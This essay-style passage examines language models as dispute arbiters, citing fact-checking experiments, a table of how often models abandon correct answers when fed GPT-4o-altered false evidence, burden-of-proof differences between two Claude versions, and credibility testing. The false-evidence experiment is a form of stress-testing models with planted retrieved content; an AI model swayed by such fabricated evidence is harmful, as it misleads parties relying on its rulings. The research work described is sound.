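The dataset's labels are uncertain. When two reviewers relabelled 20 claims, they gave the same answer on only 10, and they never both thought the conflict should stand. Xu therefore presents the rates as departures from the dataset's labels, not as confirmed errors. "Refutes" seems a reasonable answer to the claim about masks if the claim refers to people in general.

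### When ruling for one side is an error

Xu's models could answer that the evidence conflicts, but a court usually has to rule for someone. Most contested cases have evidence on both sides, and judges are supposed to discuss the losing side's evidence. An arbiter that describes the sister's statement and then rules for the bank has not necessarily made a mistake, because it may have good reason to believe the thief.

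In a dispute between a bank and a cardholder where the bank has the burden of proof, a language model makes a mistake if it finds the two witnesses equally believable and still rules for the bank. It also makes a mistake if it lists the sister's statement without explaining why the thief's outweighs it, because the cardholder then has no reasoning to challenge on appeal.

A counterfactual test can show whether such an explanation affected the verdict by varying the strength of the opposing evidence. In one version, the sister remembers only a remark from years ago. In another, she produces a message from the week before the theft in which the cardholder says she has memorised her new PIN and shredded the letter. If the bank wins equally often in both versions, the arbiter is listing the evidence without weighing it.

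Whether an error changes the verdict depends on its direction. An arbiter that treats evenly balanced evidence as *disproving* the bank's allegation still reaches the right verdict, though for a slightly wrong reason. But if it treats that evidence as *proving* the allegation, the cardholder loses a case she should have won. Xu's rates combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often these errors would change who wins.

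An operator cannot translate Xu's four answers directly into verdicts, because conflicting evidence may still favour one side enough to meet the civil standard, as it did in the bank's claim against the neighbour. The arbiter also has to report how strongly the evidence supports each side.

### Evidence that contradicts the model's beliefs

The evidence in a file may also conflict with something the model already believes. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. This too was a fact-checking experiment, and "arbitration" in the title does not mean legal arbitration.

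The researchers repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true without giving them any evidence. When a model was right, they gave it false evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the genuine evidence. When it was wrong, they gave it the genuine evidence. The table covers claims on which the model had given the same answer every time.

| Model | Abandoned a right answer given false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer given accurate evidence |
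|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues want the first figure to be low and the second high, because a fact-checker's job is to find the truth. An arbiter that decides on the record should generally follow the evidence in both situations, so both should be high. None of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, met that standard. Even when the evidence was accurate, they gave up a firmly held wrong answer less than half the time.

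Five of the seven models were more easily swayed by false evidence than by accurate evidence. This may be because the false evidence, which GPT-4o generated, contradicted the claim more directly than genuine evidence usually does.

An arbiter should decide on the record because the parties can answer only what they can see. Suppose it believes that 80 percent of people who report stolen cards had kept the PIN with the card. If that belief decides the case, the cardholder never gets a chance to dispute the figure or show that she is one of the other 20 percent. The bank could put the figure in evidence, and 80 percent is above the civil threshold. Many lawyers would still object to a ruling based on the figure alone, because it does not show what this cardholder did.

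An arbiter can follow the record and still doubt a document in it. Judges rely on common knowledge, and an arbiter that suspects a forgery should say so and let the parties respond. It should not decide the case on a belief it has never disclosed.

A model can't have learned from its training data where one cardholder kept her PIN. The part of the experiment closest to this situation therefore used news events from after the models' training ended. When given an accurate report, models corrected between 24 percent (Phi-4) and 95 percent (Llama 3 8B) of their consistent wrong answers. However, all the claims in this part were true, so a model that accepted every document would have scored 100 percent.

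### A dormant card and two readings of the burden

Two versions of a model can also assign the burden of proof differently. The Wolters Kluwer post on the Lemon disputes describes one of the cases that changed between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A customer challenged a payment of about $60 to an online processor, made with a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment.

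Opus 4.7 considered this a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still bore the burden of proof. It reasoned that a payment to a legitimate processor was more consistent with a third-party data breach than with a proven failure by Lemon.

The two versions may have agreed about what happened. If a data breach at another company exposed the card details, the customer probably didn't authorise the payment. That should be enough if customers have to prove only that a payment was unauthorised, but not if they must also prove that Lemon was at fault. If Lemon has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, as a rule modelled on clause 9 might require, Lemon should lose because it lacks authentication evidence.

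The correct outcome therefore depends on Lemon's rules, which the post doesn't quote. Both versions had the same decision rules, so either one version misread them or the rules allowed both readings. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by stating in the prompt which facts each party must prove and to what standard. A model might still not follow the instruction, but the departure would be easy to identify.

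Requiring documents from the customer puts the customer at a disadvantage, because a company keeps records of logins and authentication checks, while a customer who did nothing has few documents to prove it. An arbiter that applies the burden strictly can still account for this by asking the company for its records and drawing an adverse inference if the company refuses.

### Whether a witness is telling the truth

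The outcome of the card dispute may depend on whether the arbiter believes the thief or the sister, but neither fact-checking experiment asked a model to decide whether a person was lying.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that the documents in a case often don't reveal whether a witness is credible, because judging credibility involves demeanour and other cues that a transcript leaves out. This may matter less than it seems, since people are generally poor at detecting lies from demeanour. A transcript also preserves contradictions and can reveal motives. For example, a thief who cooperates might be hoping for a lighter sentence, and a defendant's sister has an obvious reason to help.

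Recent experiments have studied credibility only indirectly. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 a sexual assault case that researchers had earlier tested on human mock jurors. It varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting, and examined whether credibility might explain their effects. This design can show what affects a model's credibility judgments, but not whether they are correct, because nobody knows whether an invented witness is lying. Wu's experiment with simulated jurors left out cross-examination on the credibility of other evidence, which lawyers usually use to expose a false account.

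Even an honest expert witness may overstate what a method can prove. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* summarises a 2025 study of forensic testimony that compared standard models with models given specialist knowledge. The researchers concluded that this knowledge could significantly improve a model's ability to assess forensic claims. A court that gave a model such material would also have to show it to the parties, or the arbiter would again be relying on something outside the record.

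A proper test of how well a model judges credibility needs witnesses whose honesty the tester can verify. Researchers could give volunteers a card and a PIN, secretly record whether each one kept them together, and pay all of them to persuade a questioner that they had not. The model would read the transcripts, including cross-examination, and estimate the probability that each volunteer was telling the truth. Some human judges could read the same transcripts while others watched the interviews, which would show how much accuracy people lose by working from text.
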